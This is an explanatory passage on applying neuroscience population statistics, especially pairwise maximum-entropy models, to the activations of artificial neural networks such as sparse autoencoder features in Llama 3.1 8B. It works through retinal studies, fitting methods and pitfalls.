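# Population-level statistics from neuroscience applied to the activations of artificial neural networks

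## Reading a network by single features and by whole populations

Population statistics measure how the neurons in a group vary together. Neuroscientists developed them as their instruments began to record many cells at once, and use them to estimate, for example, how many dimensions the joint activity fills and how similarly two brains arrange the same set of stimuli. An artificial neural network yields data of the same form, since each unit produces a number for every input and a researcher can save all of them. Interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, has mostly examined these numbers one neuron or one learned feature at a time. A smaller line of work computes population statistics on them, because some of what a network has learned may lie in the relations between its units and be undetectable in any single unit.

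### What a recording of a network contains

A unit in an artificial network takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a nonlinear function to it. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the transformer, the layered design that modern language models use. The model first splits a text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. A common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers, which successive layers adjust based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

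The adjustments are additions. In Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the vectors after layer $\ell$ appear as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ holds the tokens' starting vectors, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ adds, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what its feed-forward part adds. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. The attention part's output is a sum over attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Each head computes a weight for every position it can draw on and adds the weighted average of their contents. Because the heads' outputs are summed, a researcher can record or remove the contribution of a single head.

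The activity matrix arranges these recordings in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. An input may be an image, a prompt or a single token. A unit may be a neuron, an attention head or a feature extracted by another method, and every statistic computed from the matrix depends on this choice. An attention head's contribution, for instance, is a vector, so the analyst has to reduce it to one number, such as its length, before entering it in the table.

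In this example, two small networks, A and B, have three units each and receive the same four inputs. A 1 means the unit is on.

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | A, unit 3 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | B, unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

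Networks A and B have three units each, and every unit is on for two of the four inputs, so all six have the same mean and variance. In A, the units switch together, so the state of one determines the other two. In B, no two units are correlated, and each pair is on together for one input in four, as expected if they were independent. But unit 3 is on only when exactly one of units 1 and 2 is on, and always on in that case. Summarising each unit separately would not distinguish A from B. Adding pairwise correlations would reveal the dependence in A, but B's units would still appear independent. The pairwise maximum-entropy model would also treat B's units as independent, because it uses only means and pairwise correlations.

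### What feature-level methods can miss

The oldest feature-level method is to take one neuron and find out what activates it. Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation for the behaviour of each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller language model. Keller and Eisenmann report that the explanations correlated at 0.8 or better with the actual behaviour of more than a thousand neurons but failed for the vast majority. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Published estimates of the share of single-concept units in language models range from 0 to 35 percent, according to Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. Neurons may be polysemantic partly because, as *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out, a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept a direction at right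 angles to all the others, so concepts spread over many neurons and neurons carry many concepts.

A linear probe looks for a direction in the activity of a whole layer rather than at a single neuron. The researcher collects activations for labelled inputs, such as true and false statements, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of all the layer's units. Lennart Bürger and colleagues did this with layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and according to Keller and Eisenmann, their classifier separated true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy after some preprocessing. Neuroscientists have long used essentially the same technique on brain scans, under the name multi-voxel pattern analysis. Although a probe reads a whole population, it counts as a feature-level method here because it returns one direction for one concept that the researcher chose in advance,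 so it cannot find a concept nobody thought to label. A probe's success also does not show that the network uses the information, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) insists. In human vision, too, researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person categorises it.

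Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary's directions, and $z$ records how strongly each feature is active. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$ while keeping few features active at a time, either by penalising the size of $z$ or by zeroing all but its $k$ largest entries. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to neuroscience work of the 1990s on sparse coding, which decomposed each natural image into a few basic signals and found a surprising match between those signals and cells in the visual cortex.

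SAE features are usually much easier to interpret than neurons, but the training objective does not record which features occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two true features always occur together in the data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If they occur together often but not always, the SAE may learn both, but the link between them must be computed afterwards from an activity matrix whose columns are features. A concept may also be spread across several features. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for "starts with S" that does not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction.

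The dictionary also changes with the random seed, and often fewer than half of its features reappear in a new run, according to the same survey. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports, however, that the subspaces spanned by groups of features do recur between runs. This is some evidence that groups are a better unit of description than single features, at least for SAEs.

One source of the instability shows up in a simple population statistic, the first principal component, which is the direction along which activations vary most. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few enormous activation values can concentrate up to 99.9 percent of the variance along this direction. Each SAE run then rebuilds the direction from a different set of features. On average, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in a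 second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. When Delisle and Tan removed the component before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top features common to two runs rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models.

The shape of a whole category is even harder to see one feature at a time. Suppose a layer places the twelve months around a circle. A probe for "January" finds one direction, and an SAE may return twelve correct features, one for each month. Only comparing the positions of all twelve reveals the circle, in which December is next to January.

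### Why neuroscientists turned to populations

Early electrodes could record only one or a few cells at a time, which shaped early theories. Hu and colleagues recount that researchers who found face-selective neurons first proposed such cells as the answer to how the brain represents objects, then turned to the information that many cells carry jointly, and later to how joint activity unfolds in time. Better electrodes and imaging made this shift practical, and experimental findings also motivated it. *A generative spike train model with time-structured higher order correlations* summarizes many experiments showing that recorded groups of neurons have different statistics from those one would get by assembling the cells one at a time. In the prefrontal cortex, a team could still decode task variables after excluding every neuron individually selective for them. Berry and Tkačik (2020), in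 *Clustering of Neural Activity*, argued from retinal recordings that joint activity falls into discrete clusters. The same stimulus evokes the same cluster even though single cells vary, and the clusters encode different visual features from the cells that make them up.

Some of the reasons for studying populations were practical. Functional MRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its users could not study single cells. They could still compare distances between activity patterns, which this averaging partly preserves. Mineault and colleagues give this as one reason the geometry of representations became so prominent in human neuroscience. The activation of every unit in an artificial network can be measured exactly, so using the method there needs a separate justification.

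Some researchers still defend the single neuron as a unit of analysis. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological constraints can align one cell's responses with the brain's algorithm so closely that the responses reveal which algorithm is running. Evidence from artificial networks is mixed. Several studies found that strongly selective units mattered little for performance, or were even associated with worse performance, while others found interpretable units whose manipulation changed the output as expected.

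### What changes in an artificial network

Chris Olah, a founder of the interpretability field, listed the practical advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A researcher can record every neuron for millions of inputs, without recording noise, and the neurons stay the same between experiments. The researcher can also inspect the connections and their strengths. Different laboratories can study the identical network, so when one group finds a car-detecting neuron, others can study that same neuron.

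Complete recording removes a standard worry. In a brain, two cells may correlate because both receive input from a third that no electrode reached. In a network the third unit is on the same disk. (An analyst who selects a few hundred units out of many thousands brings the problem back, and many do.)

Animals respond variably even to very similar stimuli, as Wei, Inagaki and colleagues (2019) note in *An orderly single-trial organization of population dynamics in premotor cortex*, and many of the statistical methods in neuroscience exist to handle or exploit that variability. Most artificial networks don't vary in this way. Sampling adds chance to the text that a language model writes, but the same text gives the same activations, apart from rounding. Anyone who wants to study noise correlations in these networks must therefore decide what to count as noise. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the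 Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warned that such decisions would probably have a large effect on the results.

Activations are also continuous numbers rather than spikes, so methods that rely on precise spike timing or brain oscillations cannot be applied. Methods built for on/off patterns require the analyst to choose a threshold. A standard transformer processes a text in a single pass through its layers, without recurrence, so tools that follow activity around a loop over time cannot be applied directly.

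The largest difference between studying brains and studying artificial networks is that researchers can intervene on a network much more easily. Ablation means removing or zeroing a component and observing what the system then does worse. This takes surgery, drugs or light-sensitive proteins in an animal, but only a line of code in a network, where it works for any unit or set of units. Olah's essay cites experiments in which ablating neurons in an image generator removed trees or windows from its pictures, and ablating features in a game-playing agent left it unable to detect one kind of enemy but kept its other skills intact.

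### What interpretability has borrowed

Mineault and colleagues wrote their roadmap to assess what neuroscience could do for AI safety, and one chapter covers interpretability methods. Much of that chapter is a table matching neuroscience methods with their existing counterparts in interpretability: sparse coding with SAEs, multi-voxel pattern analysis with probes, and representational similarity analysis with centered kernel alignment, a related score. They recommend borrowing tools that interpretability has seldom tried, particularly dynamical systems analysis and methods from connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring. They also suggest applying neuroscience's tools to recurrent models, which suit them better. Their list of population methods omits pairwise maximum-entropy models and noise correlations. They acknowledge that such borrowing has limits, because much of neuroscience's toolbox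 was built to cope with noisy and partial recordings, and interpretability may already have absorbed many of the useful insights.

The surveys of 2026 call for few new imports from neuroscience. Keller and Eisenmann note the kinship between the two fields' methods and see a possible convergence. Barez and colleagues credit neuroscience with sparse coding but are wary of similarity scores, which they describe as fragile evidence that different models share the same representations. Hu and colleagues want to import neuroscience's caution about inference. In their view, researchers should treat the choice between neuron, feature, circuit and population as a hypothesis to test, and should not assume that a network is organised at a given level just because their method works there.

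Neuroscientists vary in their enthusiasm for studying language models. At Cosyne 2026, a large computational neuroscience conference, Olah asked the audience to help make sense of these models. One attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), reports that the audience applauded an openly antagonistic question, and suggests that most people who stayed in neuroscience did so because they want to understand brains.

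### Three questions for a population result

A population statistic always produces a number, and often a striking plot, but how useful the result is depends on the answers to three questions.

- Does the tool find structure that is invisible in single features?
- Does it beat a cheaper statistic and a null distribution?
- Does intervention confirm it?

A statistic computed over many units may still capture information that is visible in single units. A serious test, like the one in the prefrontal experiment, removes the units that carry the information individually and checks whether the rest still carry it jointly. For a language model, the fair comparison is with the best available feature-level account, which will usually be a probe or an SAE rather than a raw neuron.

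Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) gave the classic statement of the demand for a simpler statistic in *Structure in Neural Population Recordings*. They argued that before claiming a population-level discovery, neuroscientists must check whether the structure is an expected by-product of simpler features already known to exist in the data. One way to check is to build a null distribution by shuffling each column of the activity matrix separately, which preserves every unit's mean and variance but breaks up the joint patterns. Repeating this many times shows how often the shuffled tables match the real one. In the example above, a shuffle reproduces network A's perfect agreement once in 36 tries and network B's rule once in nine, so four inputs would be far too few to establish B's rule.

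Shuffling tests whether there is any joint structure, but not whether training produced it. Testing that requires a comparison with a network of the same design and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis, run without correction for multiple comparisons, found emotion-related activity in a dead fish. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with fully random weights. On 300 film-review sentences, uncorrected correlations with sentiment were nominally significant, and a probe predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. Correcting for multiple comparisons eliminates the significant correlations, but it does not resolve cases where an effect is large relative to chance and no larger than in a random network.

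Lindsay proposed ranking a tool's possible outcomes by how well they guide interventions. At the lowest level, the result is null or uninterpretable. The next level offers some intuition, the third gives a definite idea for an experiment, and at the highest, the experiment confirms the idea. Lindsay's example is a network that classifies handwritten digits despite added image noise. Suppose an analysis separates the network's activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If that description is right, deleting the noise components should improve classification, so a failure to improve would show that the description is wrong.

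Ablation can miss a component's role because networks have other routes to the same result. After researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. An ablation that changes nothing therefore does not refute a claim about the component. Damage alone does not prove much either, because almost any large enough disturbance makes a model worse at something. An ablation is informative when researchers use the population statistic to predict in advance which behaviour will suffer, by how much compared with removing other units of similar size, and what will stay intact.

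## The pairwise maximum-entropy model and its first use on retinal cells

The pairwise maximum-entropy model is the least structured probability distribution over on/off patterns that matches each unit's mean and every pair's correlation. It has the same form as the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets, and often goes by that name. It is useful mainly because it separates a direct statistical link between two units from a correlation that arises through other units. Its best-known early success was with salamander retinal cells. Neuroscientists then argued over how much that success meant, and much of their argument also applies to artificial networks.

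### Deriving the model

Let $s_i$ be +1 when unit $i$ is on and −1 when it is off. A group of $N$ units has $2^N$ possible patterns, which is 1,024 for ten units and about a trillion for forty. No recording is long enough to count how often each of a trillion patterns occurs, but an hour of data is enough to estimate each unit's mean $\langle s_i\rangle$ and each pair's average product $\langle s_i s_j\rangle$. When both means are zero, the average product is the ordinary correlation coefficient.

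Infinitely many distributions share the same means and average products. The maximum-entropy principle picks the one with the largest entropy, $S=-\sum_s p(s)\ln p(s)$, which measures how uncertain an observer is about the next pattern. Meshulam and Bialek (2024) explain in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* that this choice avoids adding information, because a distribution with lower entropy would contain some regularity that nobody measured.

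The standard way to maximise a quantity under constraints is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Here the multipliers are $h_i$ for the means, $J_{ij}$ for the average products, and $\lambda$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one:

$$\mathcal{L} = S + \sum_i h_i\Big[\sum_s p(s)s_i - \langle s_i\rangle\Big] + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\Big[\sum_s p(s)s_is_j - \langle s_is_j\rangle\Big] + \lambda\Big[\sum_s p(s)-1\Big]$$

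At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every $p(s)$ is zero:

$$-\ln p(s) - 1 + \lambda + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j = 0$$

Solving for $p(s)$ gives the model:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j\Big)$$

$Z$ is the sum of the exponential over all $2^N$ patterns, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The field $h_i$ is unit $i$'s own bias towards being on. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the direct statistical link between units $i$ and $j$. A positive coupling makes patterns in which the two units agree more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. If every coupling is zero, the units are independent. Meshulam and Bialek warn against reading a coupling as a physical connection. A coupling is symmetric by construction, whereas a synapse runs one way.

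### Two examples with three units

The table gives the pattern probabilities for two groups of three units. All six units have a mean of zero.

| Pattern (units 1, 2, 3) | Chain | Triple, true | Triple, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 9/32 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| + + − | 3/32 | 0 | 1/8 |
| + − + | 1/32 | 0 | 1/8 |
| + − − | 3/32 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| − + + | 3/32 | 0 | 1/8 |
| − + − | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| − − + | 3/32 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
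| − − − | 9/32 | 0 | 1/8 |

In the chain, units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5, as do units 2 and 3, so neighbours agree three times in four. Their coupling is half the logarithm of the odds of agreement, $\tfrac12\ln 3 = 0.549$. Units 1 and 3 agree when both neighbouring pairs agree or both disagree, which happens in 10 cases out of 16, so their correlation is 10/16 − 6/16 = 0.25. Their coupling is zero, however, because once the state of unit 2 is known, unit 3 adds no information about unit 1. A map of couplings would therefore omit the link between units 1 and 3 that a map of correlations would show.

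In the triple, the product $s_1s_2s_3$ is always +1. This is network B from the previous section with on and off swapped, so the pairwise correlations are all zero, and so are the fitted fields and couplings. The model gives equal probability to all eight patterns, so its entropy is 3 bits. Only four of those patterns occur, with equal probability, so the true entropy is 2 bits and the model assigns half of its probability to patterns that never occur.

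### Fitting the model to data

The fields and couplings that reproduce the measured averages are also the ones that make the data most probable. A simple procedure for finding them starts from a guess and raises $J_{ij}$ whenever the data's average product for that pair exceeds the model's, then repeats until the two match. The model's averages are hard to compute because each is a sum over all $2^N$ patterns. Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues (2009), in *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons*, could compute them exactly for up to about 20 cells. For larger groups, they estimated the averages by drawing random patterns from the current model. This works for a hundred or so units but becomes slow, because changing one coupling also changes the averages of other pairs.

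Pseudolikelihood fitting avoids $Z$ altogether. Take two patterns that are identical except that unit $i$ is on in one and off in the other. In the ratio of their probabilities, $Z$ cancels and so does every term without $s_i$. This leaves the probability that unit $i$ is on, given all the others:

$$P(s_i=+1\mid \text{others}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big[-2\big(h_i+\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}s_j\big)\big]}$$

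That is the equation of a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes/no outcome from a weighted sum. The fit takes five steps.

1. Choose unit $i$ and treat its column of the activity matrix as the outcome.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts this column from the other $N-1$ columns, coded as ±1.
3. Halve the intercept to get $h_i$, and halve each weight to get $J_{ij}$.
4. Repeat for every unit, which yields two estimates for each pair, one from each unit's regression.
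5. Average the two estimates.

The chain shows why this works. Unit 2 is on in 16 of the 32 cases, and unit 1 is on in 12 of those 16, so the odds that unit 1 is on when unit 2 is on are 3 to 1. These odds are the same whether unit 3 is on (9 to 3) or off (3 to 1). The regression for unit 1 therefore gives unit 3 a weight of zero and unit 2 a weight of $\ln 3 = 1.099$, half of which is the coupling of 0.549.

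For 200 units, pseudolikelihood needs 200 regressions instead of a sum over about $10^{60}$ patterns. Its estimates approach the true couplings as the sample grows if the data come from a pairwise model. Otherwise, the regressions may be inconsistent with one another, and the averaged couplings need not reproduce the measured correlations. A careful analyst therefore draws patterns from the fitted model and compares their correlations with the measured ones. Pseudolikelihood also fails on the triple. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, points out that logistic regression is itself the maximum-entropy model of one unit given its separate correlations with the others. Logistic regression explains none of the activity of a unit that is on when exactly one of two balanced inputs is on.

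### The salamander retina

In 2006, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues reported the first large test in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*. They recorded 40 ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, from a salamander retina responding to films of natural scenes. They divided about an hour of recording into 20-millisecond bins and marked each cell as on in a bin if it spiked at least once.

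The correlations were small, with ninety percent of the coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1, so treating any one pair as independent was accurate to within a few percent. But the same assumption failed badly for the population. Ten cells fired in the same bin several times a minute, whereas independent cells would have done so once every three weeks.

To see whether pairs could account for this, Schneidman and colleagues drew 250 groups of ten cells, a size at which an hour of data is enough to measure the frequency of all 1,024 patterns. They compared three entropies: $S_1$ for the model with independent cells, $S_2$ for the pairwise model and $S_N$ for the actual patterns. The difference $S_1-S_N$ is the total correlation, which includes dependencies of every order. Pairs explained the share

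$$\frac{S_1-S_2}{S_1-S_N}\approx 0.9$$

The result held for other films, for guinea pig retina and for cortical cells grown in a dish, where the share was over 95 percent. Telling the model's patterns from the real ones would typically have taken thousands of independent samples. The share applies to groups of ten cells, because the true entropy of all 40 could not be measured.

The strong collective patterns come from the combined effect of many weak couplings. By the formula for a single unit, a coupling of 0.1 multiplies a cell's odds of firing by about 1.5 when its neighbour goes from silent to firing. If ten such neighbours all go from silent to firing, the odds rise by a factor of about 55. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of cells, so the combined effect of the couplings grows faster than the population.

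Couplings and correlations often differed in the retina, as they do in the chain. One pair of cells had a correlation of 0.11 but a coupling of only −0.02, because both had strong couplings to a third cell. The signs of the three couplings conflicted in about 40 percent of groups of three cells. Such conflicts could hide a coupling, as in two cells that had a coupling of 0.13 but almost no correlation.

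Schneidman and colleagues also tested whether the film alone could explain the correlations. Their alternative model gave each cell its own firing rate at every moment of the film and assumed that the cells fired independently given those rates. It had about 10,000 parameters, compared with 55 for the pairwise model, yet it captured less of the correlation in 232 of the 250 groups. The pairwise model also outperformed a model that treated the cells as independent. Because the researchers did not manipulate the cells, the study tested only how well the pairwise model describes the firing patterns, not how the retina produces them.

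### Whether a good fit to ten cells was informative

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, argued that a good fit to so few cells may be a mathematical certainty. Let $q$ be the average probability that a cell fires in a bin. When $Nq$ is well below 1, almost every bin contains no spikes, one or two. The means and pairwise correlations already fix how often those bins occur, whatever the true distribution. Only bins with three or more spikes could expose a failure, and there are too few of them to matter. Roudi and colleagues showed that the share of total correlation the pairwise model misses is then approximately

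$$\Delta_N \approx \frac{g_{\text{pair}}}{g_{\text{ind}}}\,(N-2)\,q$$

where the two $g$ terms depend on correlations among pairs and triplets but not on $N$. The error starts near zero and grows in a straight line for any distribution. What it does once $N$ exceeds $1/q$ depends on the system, and small groups give no information about it.

They calculated that $Nq$ was about 0.35 for Schneidman and colleagues' groups of ten cells. That made it hard to justify the 2006 paper's extrapolation that, in a group of about 200 cells, each cell's state would be almost fully predictable from the others. Shorter bins lower $q$ and so automatically improve the fit, but they also make neighbouring bins more dependent on each other, and the model does not include this dependence.

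Roudi and colleagues also gave a quick check for the uninformative regime. With off coded as 0 and on as 1, couplings in that regime are close to $\ln\big[\langle r_ir_j\rangle/(\langle r_i\rangle\langle r_j\rangle)\big]$, the log of how much more often two cells fire together than independent cells would. (Couplings in the ±1 coding are a quarter as large.) If the fitted couplings follow this formula, the model adds almost nothing to a table of pairwise counts.

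When Tkačik and colleagues applied this formula to the salamander cells, it failed. For groups of ten cells, a model built from it had about a hundred times the error of the full fit, so the couplings did contain more than the pairwise counts. They then fitted the pairwise model to all 40 cells. The average cell fired in 2.4 percent of bins, which puts $Nq$ close to 1. Using 820 means and correlations, the model captured the trend in about 10,000 triplet correlations, though it overestimated the large ones by about 7 percent. It clearly underestimated how often all the cells were silent, predicting 50.2 percent of bins when the true figure was 55.0 percent.

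Meshulam and Bialek review the later recordings of 100 to 160 cells from the same kind of retina. For models of up to 120 cells, the fit to held-out data was within one percent of the fit to the training data, so overfitting was not a problem. However, the models' errors in predicting how many cells fired together grew with population size. Researchers corrected these errors by also requiring the model to match the distribution of $K$, the number of active cells. This K-pairwise model could predict a cell's firing from the other cells' states without using the film. For 120 cells, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.8 with the average cell's actual firing rate over time.

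These results answer the strong form of the objection, since the model kept most of its accuracy where nothing guaranteed it. They also confirm that ten cells were too few to reveal its faults. Hegade (2026), in *Higher-order interactions renormalize the thermodynamic signature of neural population codes*, fitted pairwise and triplet models exactly to groups of up to 20 cells from salamanders and marmosets. Triplet terms improved the prediction of held-out data at every size, and in the salamander the gain rose from 0.002 to 0.031 nats per bin between 8 and 20 cells. (A nat is a unit of log-likelihood.)

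Hegade mainly studied the specific heat, which measures how widely the log-probabilities of a model's patterns vary. Some neuroscientists take a peak in it as evidence that a population is near a critical point, the boundary between two kinds of collective behaviour. In one marmoset recording, adding triplet terms raised the peak with 23.5-millisecond bins and lowered it with 11.8-millisecond bins. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron? (2026)* concludes more generally that whether pairs are adequate depends on the observation scale as well as on the system. Simões, Lombardi and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality*. They found the peak in cultures whose bursts of activity looked critical, but it was equally strong in cultures that a drug had pushed past that state into excessive activity.

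### Choosing which correlations to keep

A full pairwise model of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million couplings, too many to fit exactly and usually too many to estimate. Minimax entropy is a principle for choosing a smaller set. Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax entropy*, start from the fact that for a maximum-entropy model $P$ that matches its chosen averages, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, is a difference of entropies:

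$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{true}}\,\|\,P) = S(P)-S(P_{\text{true}})$$

The true entropy is fixed, so the best set of correlations is the one whose maximum-entropy model has the lowest entropy. In the chain of three, a model with no correlations has an entropy of 3 bits. Including one neighbour correlation lowers this by 0.19 bits, while including the correlation between the ends instead lowers it by only 0.05 bits. Once the model includes both neighbour correlations, adding the correlation between the ends doesn't lower the entropy further, because the model already predicts it.

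Large systems have too many possible sets of correlations to try them all, so a practical algorithm adds whichever correlation lowers the entropy most at each step. In *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops*, Carcamo and Lynn (2024) gave an exact version of this algorithm for networks in which each new neuron connects to two that are already linked. They applied it to 45 recordings of about 10,000 neurons each from the visual system of mice. The chosen correlations were 0.04 percent of all pairs and lowered the model's entropy by 10.9 percent relative to independent neurons, compared with 0.5 percent for random networks of the same kind. Choosing correlations between the physically closest neurons lowered the entropy by 0.004 bits per neuron, compared with 0.025 for the algorithm's choice.

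The 10.9 percent is not directly comparable to the retina's 90 percent, because it is a share of the neurons' independent entropy rather than of the total correlation. No one can measure the true entropy of 10,000 neurons, so it is unknown how much correlation these sparse models miss. The comparison with random networks does show that a few pairs contain far more information than most.

Lynn applied the same selection to one neuron at a time, as in pseudolikelihood. In the mouse hippocampus, 15 well-chosen inputs explained half of the median neuron's variability, and about 214 explained over 90 percent. Random inputs explained almost nothing until the model included nearly all the neurons, which Lynn took as a warning of overfitting.

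Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, dispute what such percentages show about mechanism. They simulated neurons that responded only to combinations of inputs. A model without any combinations still captured about 84 percent of the available information when the inputs were on/off and highly correlated, but roughly none when they were continuous and symmetric. The pairwise model's failure to detect the rule in the triple is therefore a special case, because a higher-order rule can look like a set of direct links when the inputs are uneven and correlated.

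Their remedy is to keep the measured response to each input combination and recompute the fit as if all combinations were equally common. In hippocampal data, about half of the cases that had looked direct turned out to depend on the weighting of the combinations. They had chosen these cases because they were easy to predict from direct links, so this fraction does not estimate how common the problem is across neurons.

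### Applying the model to continuous activations

Applying the model to continuous activations requires choosing a threshold between off and on. Simões and colleagues had to choose one for the electrical signals from their cultures, and they counted a negative peak as an event if it exceeded four standard deviations of the electrode's noise. Some artificial units have a natural threshold at zero, including sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on most inputs. The length of an attention head's output has no natural threshold. A common choice in such cases is the median, which makes each unit count as on for half of the inputs.

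The threshold affects how much a good fit means, much as bin width does for spikes. With 100 units and a median threshold, an average of 50 are on per input, far outside the regime in which Roudi and colleagues' result guarantees a good fit. With 100 features, each active on one token in a thousand, $Nq$ is 0.1 and the pairwise model will fit almost anything.

Thresholding can also create couplings. Suppose three continuous units follow a joint normal distribution with the chain's correlations, 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the ends. The ends have no direct link. After a median split, the neighbour correlations fall to 0.333 and the end correlation to 0.161. A chain of on/off units would have an end correlation of only 0.333² = 0.111, so the fitted model has a coupling of 0.062 between the ends, about a fifth of the neighbours' 0.327. This coupling appears because thresholding removes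 some of the information in the middle unit that explained the correlation between the ends.

One alternative is to skip the threshold. For continuous variables, the maximum-entropy model that matches means and covariances is a normal distribution, and its couplings come directly from the inverse of the covariance matrix. Carcamo and colleagues describe its use on brain scans, where a well-chosen 10 percent of the covariances captured over 90 percent of the information in the full normal model. The model suits units whose values spread smoothly around an average better than it suits sparse features, because a normal distribution cannot represent a unit that is exactly zero most of the time.

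The number of couplings determines how much data the fit needs. A hundred units have 4,950 couplings and a thousand have 499,500. Tkačik and colleagues had 189,950 time bins for their 820 parameters, but because successive bins resembled each other, they counted only about 70,000 independent samples, or 85 per parameter. Tokens from the same document are also not independent samples. In *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons*, Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues (2025) note that with fewer samples than units, the estimated correlations are not independent of one another. They propose matching the distributions of a few weighted sums of activity instead of the correlation of every pair.

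Rarely active units need even more data. Two independent features that are each active on 1 percent of inputs will be active together about ten times in 100,000 inputs, so the estimate of their co-occurrence rate has an error of roughly 30 percent. If they are never active together in the sample, a logistic regression without a penalty on large weights can push their coupling towards minus infinity. Higher-order terms are even harder to estimate. According to *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems (2026)*, the data they require grow exponentially with the order.

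The mix of inputs can create couplings even with unlimited data. Suppose half of the inputs are computer code and half are prose. Two units are each on for 90 percent of the code and 10 percent of the prose, and within either type they are independent. In the pooled data, both have a mean of zero and their correlation is 0.64, which gives a coupling of 0.758, larger than any in the chain. This is a signal correlation, which arises when two units' average responses change together across conditions. It has the same statistical structure as the chain with its middle unit unrecorded, with the input type in place of that unit. Adding a third column that records whether the input is code or prose reduces the coupling to zero.

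The retinal recordings also pooled every moment of a film. Tkačik and colleagues defended this by arguing that the brain receives only the retina's output and cannot replay the scene to separate the causes of a correlation. That defence is much weaker for a language model, because a researcher can choose and label the inputs. The researcher can also test directly whether the mix of inputs produces a coupling, by shuffling each unit's values separately within each input type and refitting the model. The shuffle preserves how each unit responds to code and to prose but removes any link between units within a type. In the example, the coupling stays at 0.758 because the mix of inputs produced all of it.

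## Couplings between sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) fitted the pairwise maximum-entropy model to SAE features to find out which features jointly describe one curved concept, such as the days of the week or the range of temperatures. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The couplings recovered several known groups of features, but in the one direct comparison, simply counting how often features fire together did about as well.

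### Curved concepts and straight features

The days of the week are the best-known curved concept in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in order around a circle. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates any point on it, but it spans a two-dimensional plane. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that temperatures lie along a line, years along a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. For temperature, they collected activations from 150 prompts, each stating a different number of degrees Fahrenheit.

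They treat an activation vector $x$ as a sum of points, one from each manifold that applies to the current text:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i$$

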